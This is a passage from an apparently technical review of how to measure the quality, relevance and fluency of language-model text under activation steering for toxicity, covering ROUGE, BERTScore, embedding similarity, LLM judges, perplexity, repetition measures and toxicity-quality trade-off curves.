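They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They computed the toxicity vector from 100 pairs of short texts written by another language model. In each pair, one text was toxic and the other conveyed the same information politely. A positive steering strength made the text more toxic. They tried strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting, and scored the summaries against the human references with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning.

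For Llama 8B, the scores for sentiment steering were stable between strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. For toxicity steering, they dropped substantially as soon as the strength exceeded 1. Across all models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction did substantial damage, though less to larger models. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that fitted the property, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. With the toxicity vector, they often repeated toxic keywords in loops.

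These toxicity results come mainly from tests of inducing toxicity. Braun and colleagues also steered away from it, but the unsteered summaries contained almost none, so there was little to reduce. For Llama 1B on the news articles, the average toxicity score was 0.00 without steering and at strengths of −1, −2 and 1, and reached only 0.10 at a strength of 2. They think that safety training made the models hard to steer towards toxicity, and that only strengths high enough to ruin the text could overcome this. The sharp fall in quality beyond a strength of 1 therefore applies to steering a safety-trained model towards toxicity. Steering a toxic model away from it may reduce quality by a larger or smaller amount.

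The study also shows that style affects the score when summaries are compared with references. Similarity to the references fell slightly when the researchers used a prompt alone to ask for a more positive or negative summary, and rose slightly when they asked for simpler language. They suggest that it fell because the references are neutral in tone. Removing hostility from a summary could likewise raise its score without making it more faithful to the article.

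ROUGE can also miss an invented fact, because the invention may change very few words. In one example, an unsteered summary reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair on social media for its handling of the Malaysian Airlines disaster, and that Finnair had admitted flying over Ukraine. With positive sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5, the summary claimed that Finnair had received praise for reassuring its passengers. It still mentioned the airline, Ukraine and the apology, and so kept most of the vocabulary that a reference would contain.

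To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 250 summaries at each steering strength for faithfulness to their sources. They appear to have been steering for readability, since the simplicity grades rose with the strength.

| Steering strength | Judged faithfulness | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
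| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Across all 11 strengths tested, the correlation between the two columns is 0.99. This is a correlation between averages, and the most extreme strengths account for much of it, so it doesn't show that BERTScore can identify the unfaithful summaries at any one strength. Between strengths of 0 and 1, BERTScore fell by a tenth while judged faithfulness barely changed, probably because the summaries used simpler words than the references.

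### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A continuation can be compared with the prompt itself, because the two no longer need to share any words. An embedding model can connect "windscreen" with "parked" and place the continuation about the polite note closer to the prompt than the one about herons.

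*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) steered models towards answering 500 English prompts in another language, and measured the similarity between each prompt and its answer with a multilingual embedding model. Answers in the wrong language scored zero. An evaluator of toxicity steering could give toxic continuations zero in the same way, so that a model couldn't score well by repeating an insult from the prompt. The evaluator should still report the similarity without these zeros alongside the adjusted score, because a fall in toxicity would raise the adjusted score and look like an improvement in adherence.

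Copying the prompt is still a problem, because a copy has a similarity of 1. Refusals that restate the request can also score high. "I cannot write about the neighbour who parked across your drive again" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.63 against the original prompt, and an embedding model would probably place it close to the prompt too. The refusals in Khondaker and colleagues' experiment were easier to detect because they were generic. An evaluator who expects refusals should count them separately, by searching for common phrases and reading a sample of the outputs.

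Embedding similarity can also miss additions. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) tests a system that rewrites emotionally charged text in two modes, "balanced" and "cool", the second of which adds supplementary text. Average similarity to the original was 0.846 in balanced mode and 0.827 in cool mode. A second model then classified whether each original and its rewrite followed from one another, contradicted one another or did neither. One text followed from the other in 95.1% of balanced pairs and 27.8% of cool pairs. Few pairs were contradictory in either mode, so the extra text was mostly new information, yet average similarity was only slightly lower in cool mode.

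The same study found almost no correlation between how much the system calmed a text and how similar the result was to the original, and concluded that there is no trade-off between them. That conclusion is only as reliable as the similarity measure, which would also have missed most of the added material.

### BERTScore

BERTScore is a compromise between counting words and comparing whole texts. A language model produces a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore matches each token in the output to the most similar token in the comparison text and averages these similarities to get the precision. Matching in the other direction gives the recall, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE. An output containing "neighbour" can therefore get partial credit when the comparison text has "next door", whereas ROUGE gives none for that match.

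Its main weakness is that the scores often fall within a narrow range. In the rewriting experiment, the model that often refused had mostly not done the task, yet it scored 84.41, close to the 88.22 of the model that explained first. The model that left almost a third of its outputs toxic had the highest of the three scores, 96.51.

The range also depends on which language model supplies the vectors. Braun and colleagues' unsteered summaries had a BERTScore of 0.60, or 60 out of 100, far below the score of the model that often refused. The tasks also differed, but the contrast shows why readers need the name of the underlying model and a baseline from the same experiment to interpret a BERTScore.

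### LLM judges of relevance

A judge can easily handle the polite note if the evaluator asks it whether the continuation follows on from the prompt. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a study of steering towards chosen words, the judge is given the prompt, the unsteered continuation and the steered one. It is told to grade the target concept, fluency and overall success, and not to give credit for a single mention of the target word. None of the grades covers adherence to the prompt, so a fluent continuation could reach the target concept by abandoning the prompt and still get full marks.

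Bas and Novak (2025) measured relevance in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* and found that steering greatly reduced it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and impressions of public figures, using a difference-of-means vector at one layer. For comparison, they prompted the unsteered model and GPT-4 to show the same behaviours. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance, with a separate request for each.

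| | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | about 88 |
| Relevance | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models |

Coherence covered both logical consistency and fluency. Relevance, the closer of the two to prompt adherence, meant keeping to the subject of the question, with deductions for digressions and invented facts. Bas and Novak report that steered models often stopped addressing the question and focused entirely on the behaviour. Relevance and coherence both fell as steering strength rose and approached zero at the highest strengths, while the behaviour was most evident at low to moderate strengths.

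These averages probably exaggerate the loss at a well-chosen strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and describe the averages as covering all trials, which suggests that they include settings nobody would use. However, the grading could have made the steered averages too high if incoherent text more often led GPT-4.1 to refuse or to give too little probability to any number, because those replies counted as missing rather than as zero. Bas and Novak do not name toxicity among the behaviours, and all of their vectors added a behaviour, whereas a detoxification vector would remove one.

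Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjusted the strength of each steering method until its average coherence grade matched that of prompting. They then measured how strongly the responses showed three undesirable traits, including sycophancy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trait score was 95.7 with prompting and 30.2 with a difference-of-means vector at one layer. Their best method, which steers every layer by an amount that varies from token to token, reached 96.4. Bas and Novak's poor results are therefore a good reason to be wary of simple steering at one layer, but more elaborate steering can avoid much of the loss of coherence.

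Equal coherence doesn't guarantee equal relevance, however. In the AxBench benchmark, judges grade the target concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method got a higher combined score than prompting on the smaller of two models, 0.871 to 0.731. The separate grades showed that the gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, while relevance dropped noticeably.

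Judges have failures of their own. One may treat a refusal as relevant because it addresses the request, or mark down a civil continuation of a hostile prompt because the tone has changed. Bas and Novak also warn that a judge may prefer exaggerated, caricature-like responses because the behaviour is easier to spot in them. Clear instructions can prevent some of these errors. For continuations, the evaluator could ask for these grades:

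- 0 if the continuation is about something else, or makes no sense after the prompt;
- 1 if it stays on the subject but only repeats the prompt, or follows on awkwardly;
- 2 if it follows on naturally, even if it is less hostile than the prompt.

Refusals should have a separate label, because whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the prompt. It may be the right response to a request for abuse and a clear fault in response to a question about parking. Like the human raters, the judge shouldn't know which texts were steered. The people who rate a sample for toxicity can also grade the same texts for relevance.

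### Choosing a measure for the task

Two control groups make any of these measures easier to interpret. The first is unsteered continuations paired with their own prompts, which show what normal adherence looks like. The second is the same continuations paired with the wrong prompts, which show how the measure scores off-topic text. Suppose the average embedding similarity is 0.46 for the correct pairs, 0.12 for the wrong ones and 0.37 for steered continuations. Steering has then kept (0.37 − 0.12) / (0.46 − 0.12), or about 74%, of the gap between the two control groups. If the control groups get almost the same score, as they might with ROUGE on short continuations, the measure can't detect a change of subject and the evaluator should choose another.

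A few copies of the prompt are also worth including. They will score higher than the unsteered outputs on ROUGE and embedding similarity, so a rise in these scores under steering may mean that the model is repeating the prompt.

| Task | Main measure | Comparison text | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | LLM judge of relevance | The prompt | Embedding similarity, with copies of the prompt counted separately |
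| Answer an instruction | LLM judge of whether the reply does what was asked | The instruction | Number of refusals |
| Rewrite a toxic sentence | ROUGE or BLEU, with embedding similarity | One or more human rewrites | Number of outputs identical to the source |
| Summarise a document | ROUGE and BERTScore | Reference summaries | LLM judge comparing the summary with the document, to find invented facts |

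Most toxicity experiments use the first task, for which ROUGE is the wrong tool. If judging every continuation costs too much, the evaluator can compute embedding similarity for all of them and have the judge grade a random subset at each steering strength. If the two measures show different effects of steering, reading 20 or 30 of the continuations will usually show whether the model is repeating the prompt, refusing, or following it in words that score low on embedding similarity.

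## Checking that the text is still fluent

A continuation such as "ladder ladder ladder ladder" stays on the prompt's topic but isn't readable English. Most steering researchers check for unreadable text using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity takes little compute, but very repetitive text scores well on it, so the evaluator also needs a measure of repetition.

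### How perplexity works

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_m,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_m) / m)

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the average of their logarithms is −1.90 and the perplexity is 6.7. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, and when every token has the same probability p, it is 1/p.

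Some researchers skip the exponential and report the average itself, called the cross-entropy. Herbster and colleagues prefer it because it is easier to interpret as steering strength changes. Both measures depend on the model that supplies the probabilities, so a perplexity from GPT-2 isn't comparable with one from a newer model.

### Three quantities with the same name

Papers on steering use the word "perplexity" for at least three different quantities.

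| Scoring model | Text | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside model | Steered continuations | Odd word choices and broken grammar | Repetition |
| The steered model | Fixed human text | Damage to the model's predictions | Errors that build up during generation |
| The unsteered model | Steered continuations | Departures from what the model would normally write | Repetition |

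Macocco and colleagues scored steered continuations with OLMo2-13B, a model they weren't steering, because they didn't know how each intervention had changed the steered model's own probabilities. A model damaged by steering may assign high probability to its own damaged text.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured a model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of human-written Wikipedia articles, while steering the model away from fabrication. Perplexity was 4.81 without steering. At strengths of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, it rose to 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 with a vector built from the last token of the prompt, and to 7.99, 48.17 and 276 with a vector built from the tokens of the response. Random vectors left it close to 4.81, which suggests that the damage came from the directions of the steering vectors and not just from disturbing the activations.

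The result depends heavily on which human text is used. *Whispering Experts* (2024) tested AURA, a method that dampens the neurons that best distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. AURA raised the perplexity of the model Falcon-7B by only 0.5 on Wikipedia text (from 9.0) but by 140.9 on toxic comments (from 171.0), which is roughly what a detoxification method should do. But Xu and colleagues found a similar rise on harmless tweets in African-American English, which a test on Wikipedia alone would not have shown. The evaluator should therefore include harmless text in the dialects and on the subjects that steering might suppress.

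This measure also misses errors that build on each other during generation. When a model scores human text, it gets the correct previous tokens at every step, so one bad prediction can't lead to another.

Herbster and colleagues scored the steered text with the unsteered model, which they gave a well-behaved system prompt. The score therefore measures how natural the text is by the standard of the model they were trying to restore. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) applied a similar measure to toxicity steering of Qwen2.5-7B on RealToxicityPrompts. It compared methods at steering strengths that kept their continuations about equally similar to the prompts, so that no method could look better just by changing the subject.

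But successful steering can raise this kind of perplexity. If the prompt is hostile and insults are likely under the unsteered model, that model gives a polite continuation a low probability, however well written it is. The same can happen when an outside model scores the continuation with the prompt as context. Results on harmless prompts are easier to interpret.

### Why repetitive text scores well

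Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again. If the tokens of a repetitive text typically have a probability of 0.8, its perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Good prose whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better, so the repetitive text scores much better than the good prose.

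Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect is in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They scored 2,786 texts from WikiText-2 with GPT-2 Large, then repeated the last ten tokens of each text 12 times and scored it again. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84, and no text scored worse. The texts had more than doubled in length, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, but length alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

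Macocco and colleagues give examples from their own experiments:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", and so on | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about a young rabbit with "velvety black eyes" | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The only broken text has the best perplexity score. The question about the carrot's sound is grammatical but scores worse, perhaps because it is short and uses "carrot" in an unusual place. In an earlier steering study, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B also didn't match the study's measure of coherence, probably because highly repetitive text had low perplexity. The study gave the perplexity results little weight.

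Length and punctuation also affect perplexity. In one of Wang, Deng and colleagues' examples, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined, because the first gave the model context for the second. They found that perplexity was fairly stable only for texts of more than 100 tokens, five times the length of a typical continuation in a toxicity experiment. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. A token limit that cuts a continuation off mid-sentence also removes that mark, so steered and unsteered texts should be cut off at similar rates if their perplexities are to be compared.

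A few extreme texts can dominate the average perplexity. If nine continuations have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 2,000, the mean is 218 and the median is 20. Averaging the logarithms and then taking the exponential gives 32. The median or the logarithmic average is usually the better summary, reported with a count of extreme values.

Perplexity is still useful. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity, GPT-2 perplexity and repetition both rose as they steered a larger share of the tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering every token raised the perplexity of its text from 23.0 to 48.6 and made the text more repetitive. Steering can produce odd word choices, which raise perplexity, and loops of repeated text, which lower it. In those two experiments, the odd word choices had the larger effect. At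 higher steering strengths, where loops dominate, perplexity could fall back to its original value while the text gets worse.

*CircuitSteer* sets a lower limit on perplexity as well as an upper one, accepting only settings with a normalised perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5, where 1 appears to be the level without steering. The lower limit is too low to exclude much. If the unsteered perplexity were 25, a normalised value of 0.01 would mean a perplexity of 0.25, but perplexity cannot be below 1. The accepted settings for Llama on RealToxicityPrompts include values of 0.34 for one method and 0.51 for CircuitSteer itself. Text that much more predictable than the unsteered text might be simple and fluent, or it might be repetitive, and telling the two apart requires another measure.

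### Counting repeated words and phrases

The simplest such measure is the type-token ratio. Here "types" are the different words in a text and "tokens" are all its words, not the pieces of words that a language model uses. The other common measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words:

type-token ratio = (different words) / (all words)

distinct-n = (different n-grams) / (all n-grams)

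rep-n = 1 − distinct-n

n-gram entropy = −(sum over different n-grams of f log₂ f)

where f is the share of all n-grams in the text that are that particular n-gram. Higher values mean more variety, except for rep-n, where they mean more repetition.

One of Macocco and colleagues' steered models produced the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has 10 words, six of them different. Written twice, the sentence has 20 words but still six different ones, so its type-token ratio is 6/20 = 0.30.

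| Measure | Written once | Written twice |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Rep-3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 2.50 bits | 2.67 bits |

The first three measures show the repetition clearly, but the entropy rises slightly. Longer texts can contain more distinct word pairs, so entropy has to be compared with the maximum for that length. The maximum is 3.17 bits for ten words and 4.25 bits for 20, so the repeated version falls much further short of it.

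*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) used a weighted average of the entropies of word pairs and triples to find the strengths at which steered text broke down. *RangeSWA* (2026), which isn't about steering, marks any result from one of its models as low in diversity if the entropy of single words is below 5. That threshold may suit long texts, but a 20-word continuation would always fall below it, because its entropy can't exceed about 4.3 bits even if every word is different.

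The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because even excellent writing reuses words such as "the" and "of". A good 20-word continuation might contain 18 different words, a ratio of 0.90, while a good 200-word continuation might contain 120, a ratio of 0.60. If steering shortens the continuations, the ratio will tend to rise and the text will look more varied. The usual remedy is to compute the ratio on a fixed number of words, such as the first 50 of each continuation, and to report separately how many continuations were too short.

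Definitions of rep-n also vary. Eshraghi and colleagues describe it as the fraction of n-grams in a text that recur. The doubled carrot sentence has a rep-3 of 0.56 under the formula above, but 0.89 if every occurrence of a repeated triple counts, including the first.

A repetition measure such as distinct-2 can be computed on each continuation separately or on all of them together. Scoring each one separately detects loops. Pooling them also detects a model that gives the same bland answer to every prompt, because it counts repeats across continuations. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports an unsteered distinct-2 of 0.946 for Falcon-7B, while *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports 0.616 for Llama-3.2-1B. A gap that large is more likely to come from differences in length or pooling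 than from a difference in writing quality.

The choice of n affects how much repetition distinct-n detects. In the Falcon-7B experiment, contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of difference-of-means steering, lowered distinct-1 from 0.807 to 0.638, distinct-2 from 0.946 to 0.852 and distinct-3 from 0.970 to 0.924. The model was mostly reusing single words rather than whole phrases, so distinct-3 alone would have shown little of the change.

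The Llama-3.2-1B results show why perplexity is still worth reporting. Steering cut toxicity from 8.42% to 0.06% and left distinct-2 almost unchanged, at 0.627, but perplexity rose from 17.88 to 21.07. If the text got worse, it wasn't through repetition. These figures don't show whether the 18% rise reflects clumsier writing or just less predictable subjects. *VISPA* (2026) describes a similar rise, from 13.98 to 16.05, as minimal degradation, but it also reports rates of repetition and gibberish, which makes that judgement easier to check.

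It is tempting to merge the two kinds of measure into one score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes

(distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

so that repetitive text loses points in the numerator and incoherent text loses them in the denominator. The score correctly ranks the rabbit sentence (0.35) far above "carrots are carrot" (0.02). It fails on more predictable loops, because ln(perplexity) approaches zero as perplexity approaches 1. A text with a distinct-2 of 0.37 and a perplexity of 1.25 scores 0.61, while good prose with values of 0.95 and 10 scores only 0.39. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this problem.

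Averages can hide a small number of ruined texts. If 10% of continuations are loops with a distinct-2 of 0.10 and the rest have a distinct-2 of 0.95, the average is still 0.865. Counting the texts that fail a set limit is more informative. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of tense and aspect, lists limits of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 for the repetition rates of single words, word pairs and four-word sequences. Such limits depend on text length, so the evaluator should set them from unsteered continuations, for example at the value that only 1% of those texts exceed. If 12% of steered continuations exceed that limit, steering has made some of the text more repetitive.

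In conversations, a model can also repeat what it wrote several turns earlier. Herbster and colleagues counted the sentences in each turn that closely resembled earlier sentences, and the four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so they compared steered conversations with unsteered ones of the same length. Adding a fixed vector to every token produced more repetition than their other two steering methods.

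### How well the measures match judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues tested how well these cheap measures agree with an LLM judge. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They compared five ways of changing what each model wrote:

- an instruction added before the prompt;
- further training on example sentences;
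- ITI, which adds a vector learned by a classifier that separates the two sets of training texts;
- CAA;
- Linear AcT, from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which replaces each activation value a with ωa + β and fits ω and β so that the results are distributed like activations from the target texts.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make the models write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the colour blue. The prompts were 100 short, general requests, such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story". For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A second experiment tested toxicity reduction on prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, the dataset based on real conversations.

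The judge, OLMo2-32B-IT, graded each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction, and the presence of the concept or absence of toxicity. The researchers also graded 1,200 continuations from the concept experiment and 200 from the toxicity experiment, without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for concepts, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Agreement on following the instruction was low mainly because the judge gave full marks to answers that only restated the request. For example, a model might define the word "belief" when asked to "explain a belief".

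They then averaged every measure for each of the 48 combinations of model and condition (eight models, each with no intervention and with each of the five methods in turn). They compared the averages using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the combinations in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Cheap measure | Judge's grade | Rank correlation |
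|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under OLMo2-13B | Fluency | 0 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Embedding similarity of prompt and continuation | Following the instruction | 0.83 |
| Embedding similarity of concept and continuation | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| s-nlp toxicity classifier | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |

Many steering papers use perplexity as their only check on fluency, but fluent text and repetitive loops both had low perplexity here. Some of the high values came from broken text, and others came from original writing, such as a further-trained model's description of rustling fabric as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

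The 0.81 for the type-token ratio needs more caution. The judge's instructions list repetition as a reason to give a fluency grade of 0, so a measure of repetition was bound to agree with the judge to some extent. Half of the 48 averages also come from instruction-tuned models, which the judge rated as almost perfectly fluent. Their outputs tended to have higher perplexity and to be shorter, which raises the type-token ratio. Differences between the two types of model could account for part of the 0.81. They could also hide a useful relationship between perplexity and fluency within a single model, which is what matters when choosing a value of α.

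Both fluency correlations come from the experiment that added concepts. A model steered towards carrots can easily end up repeating the word "carrot", whereas steering away from toxicity gives it no particular word to repeat. Detoxified text can still be repetitive, however. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment in *Right Token, Right Time*, steering every token raised rep-3 from 0.01 to 0.12 and lowered distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.62. A repetition measure is useful for toxicity steering too, but its correlation with fluency there may not be 0.81.

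All five correlations, like the earlier one between BERTScore and judged faithfulness, are between averages, so they don't show that a low-compute measure can identify individual bad texts. The toxicity classifier and the judge could also make the same mistakes.

Macocco and colleagues don't reject perplexity completely. They suggest that it may still be suitable for comparing models with one another, even though it is unreliable for judging individual texts. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, give a reason for caution even there, at least when perplexity measures how well models predict a known correct text. They consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right a share a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Then

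ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of 1.60. One that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 1.53 despite being less accurate, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Steering could change a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and we can't tell which of the two has changed from a small difference in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

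Macocco and colleagues also doubt that the type-token ratio will remain a good guide to fluency. Current methods often fail by producing repetitive text, and repetition is easy to count. A better method might produce vague sentences, awkward phrasing or wrong pronouns, and text with these faults can still have a normal type-token ratio.

### Having people or models grade fluency

To catch subtler damage, a person or an LLM has to read the text. The grader should see the continuation without the prompt, so that a change of subject doesn't lower the fluency grade. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used human raters, who graded 296 responses on three successive screens. They graded fluency on the first screen, which showed only the response. The second screen added the instruction, and the third showed the response with the target concept. Raters couldn't go back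 and change an earlier grade. They were told in the guidelines that "text can be completely off topic and still be perfectly well written", and to ignore endings cut off by the token limit. The same order and instructions would work for an LLM judge, with a separate request for each grade.

A trained classifier is a cheaper option. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) scored fluency with a classifier trained on human judgements of whether sentences are linguistically acceptable, and counted a text as fluent if it scored at least 0.95. Such a classifier can catch broken grammar that a repetition measure would miss. But it may well accept "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", because the sentence is grammatical, so the evaluator would still need to count repeats.

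### Why knowledge tests don't measure writing

Many steering papers also report scores on the knowledge test MMLU as evidence that steering has not damaged the model. A model usually answers an MMLU question with a single token, one of four letters. A steered model that starts repeating itself after 30 tokens can therefore keep its full score. Macocco and colleagues add that recognising facts has little to do with style or tone, which steering usually aims to change.

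A fall in MMLU is still informative because it shows that steering has damaged the model's performance on something unrelated to toxicity. Herbster and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The written tests are better suited to a toxicity evaluation. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares two replies to the same instruction. *Right Token, Right Time* reports that Llama 3.1 8B won only 38% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the judge, when every token was steered. Because the judge considers the whole reply, a loss may come from poor writing, missing information or a refusal, so AlpacaEval can't replace a separate fluency grade.

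## Comparing methods when lower toxicity costs quality

Raising the steering strength α usually lowers toxicity but makes the text worse. If a paper reports only one setting, readers can't tell whether another method would have lowered toxicity more for the same loss of quality. To compare methods fairly, evaluators need results for each method at several strengths.

### Fewer toxic outputs and fewer usable ones

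Suppose an evaluator labels 100 outputs from an unsteered model and 100 from the same model with steering. The numbers are invented.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20 | 5 |
| Coherent and non-toxic (usable) | 80 | 60 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 35 |

The toxicity rate falls by 75%, from 20% to 5%. But the number of usable outputs also falls, from 80 to 60, and the toxicity rate doesn't reflect this loss because incoherent texts count as non-toxic.

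Leaving out the incoherent texts gives a fairer figure. If we count the toxic outputs as coherent, toxicity among coherent outputs falls from 20% (20 in 100) to 7.7% (5 in 65). That is a 62% reduction, so part of the gain is real. If steering had only made 35 random outputs incoherent, 13 toxic and 52 usable ones would have remained. The steered model instead produced 5 toxic and 60 usable outputs.

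These counts don't show what the 35 incoherent outputs would have been without steering. Perhaps 15 would have been toxic and 20 usable, in which case steering made some toxic outputs incoherent but made none of them usable. Toxicity among coherent outputs would still be 7.7%. The evaluator can check for this by taking the prompts that most often led to toxic text without steering and counting how many of their steered continuations are usable.

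Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how bad a toxic output is. If a usable output is worth 1, an incoherent one 0 and a toxic one −w, the unsteered model scores 80 − 20w and the steered model 60 − 5w. Steering scores higher only if w is greater than 4/3. The right value of w is probably far above that for a children's reading app, but might not be for a tool for novelists.

The comparison should also include a simple filter, which runs a toxicity classifier on the unsteered output and withholds whatever it flags. A classifier that flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones would withhold 16 toxic and 4 harmless outputs here. That leaves 4 toxic and 76 usable outputs, which is better than steering on both counts. The filter needs a second model at run time and leaves 20 requests unanswered, but the steered model answers 35 with nonsense.

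### Drawing the curve

A trade-off curve shows the whole range of exchanges that a method offers:

1. Choose six or more values of α, including zero, and keep the prompts and sampling settings the same for all of them.
2. At each value, measure toxicity and quality on the same continuations.
3. Plot each value as a point, with toxicity on one axis and quality on the other, and join the points in order of α.
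4. Draw the other methods on the same axes.

α isn't on either axis, so differences in how papers scale it don't affect the comparison. The α values tested should be close enough together that quality doesn't collapse between neighbouring points. Any setting that is worse than another on both measures can be discarded. The remaining settings form the Pareto front, where lowering toxicity further always reduces quality.

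The share of outputs that are coherent and on topic is the easiest quality measure to interpret. Repetitive text scores well on perplexity, so a curve based on perplexity can bend back at high strengths as if the text had recovered. Each point also needs a confidence interval, since two curves that look separate may overlap once the intervals are included.

### Matching toxicity or matching quality

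Here are two invented methods. Method A at its strong setting is the steered model from the first example.

| Setting | A: toxicity rate | A: coherent outputs | B: toxicity rate | B: coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Weak | 14% | 97% | 12% | 90% |
| Medium | 9% | 90% | 8% | 80% |
| Strong | 5% | 65% | 4% | 70% |

If we fix the share of coherent outputs at 90%, A has a toxicity rate of 9% and B has 12%, so A is better. If we instead fix the toxicity rate at 5%, A has 65% coherent outputs and B has about 72.5%, estimated with a straight line between its last two points, so B is better. The curves cross, so the right choice depends on how much toxicity the user can accept.

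A paper that included only A's medium setting and B's strong setting could correctly report that B's toxicity is less than half of A's, or that A's share of coherent text is 20 percentage points higher than B's. Neither comparison would show which method is better.

Some researchers set a limit on quality loss and report the lowest toxicity within it. Fereidouni and colleagues allowed perplexity on Wikipedia text to rise by up to 5%, and the probability the model gives to the correct answer on MMLU to fall by up to 3%. Methods compared this way can still differ in quality, because one may use all of the allowance while another stops well short of it. The choice of limit can also affect the result. When Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the selection for their own method under 15 different limits, the lowest toxicity rate averaged 0.57%, close to the 0.48% in their main result. They don't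 report this check for the other methods, so we don't know how stable the gap between those methods and theirs is.

*CircuitSteer* puts a dash in its results wherever no strength meets its limits. This is better than reporting the setting that came closest. But averages across tasks can mislead if they leave out the dashes, because that favours a method that meets the limits only on easy tasks.

### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

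The evaluator should pick one value of the strength α on prompts that were not used to build the vector, then report results on a third set. *Right Token, Right Time* follows this design, with 200 texts on each side for building the vector, 100 for calibration and 300 for evaluation. It uses the largest α that preserved fluency on the calibration texts.

Choosing a setting and testing it on the same prompts makes it look better than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true toxicity rate of 2%, and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 0.5 points. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 1.2%. That looks like a 40% improvement over a typical setting, but it would disappear on new prompts.

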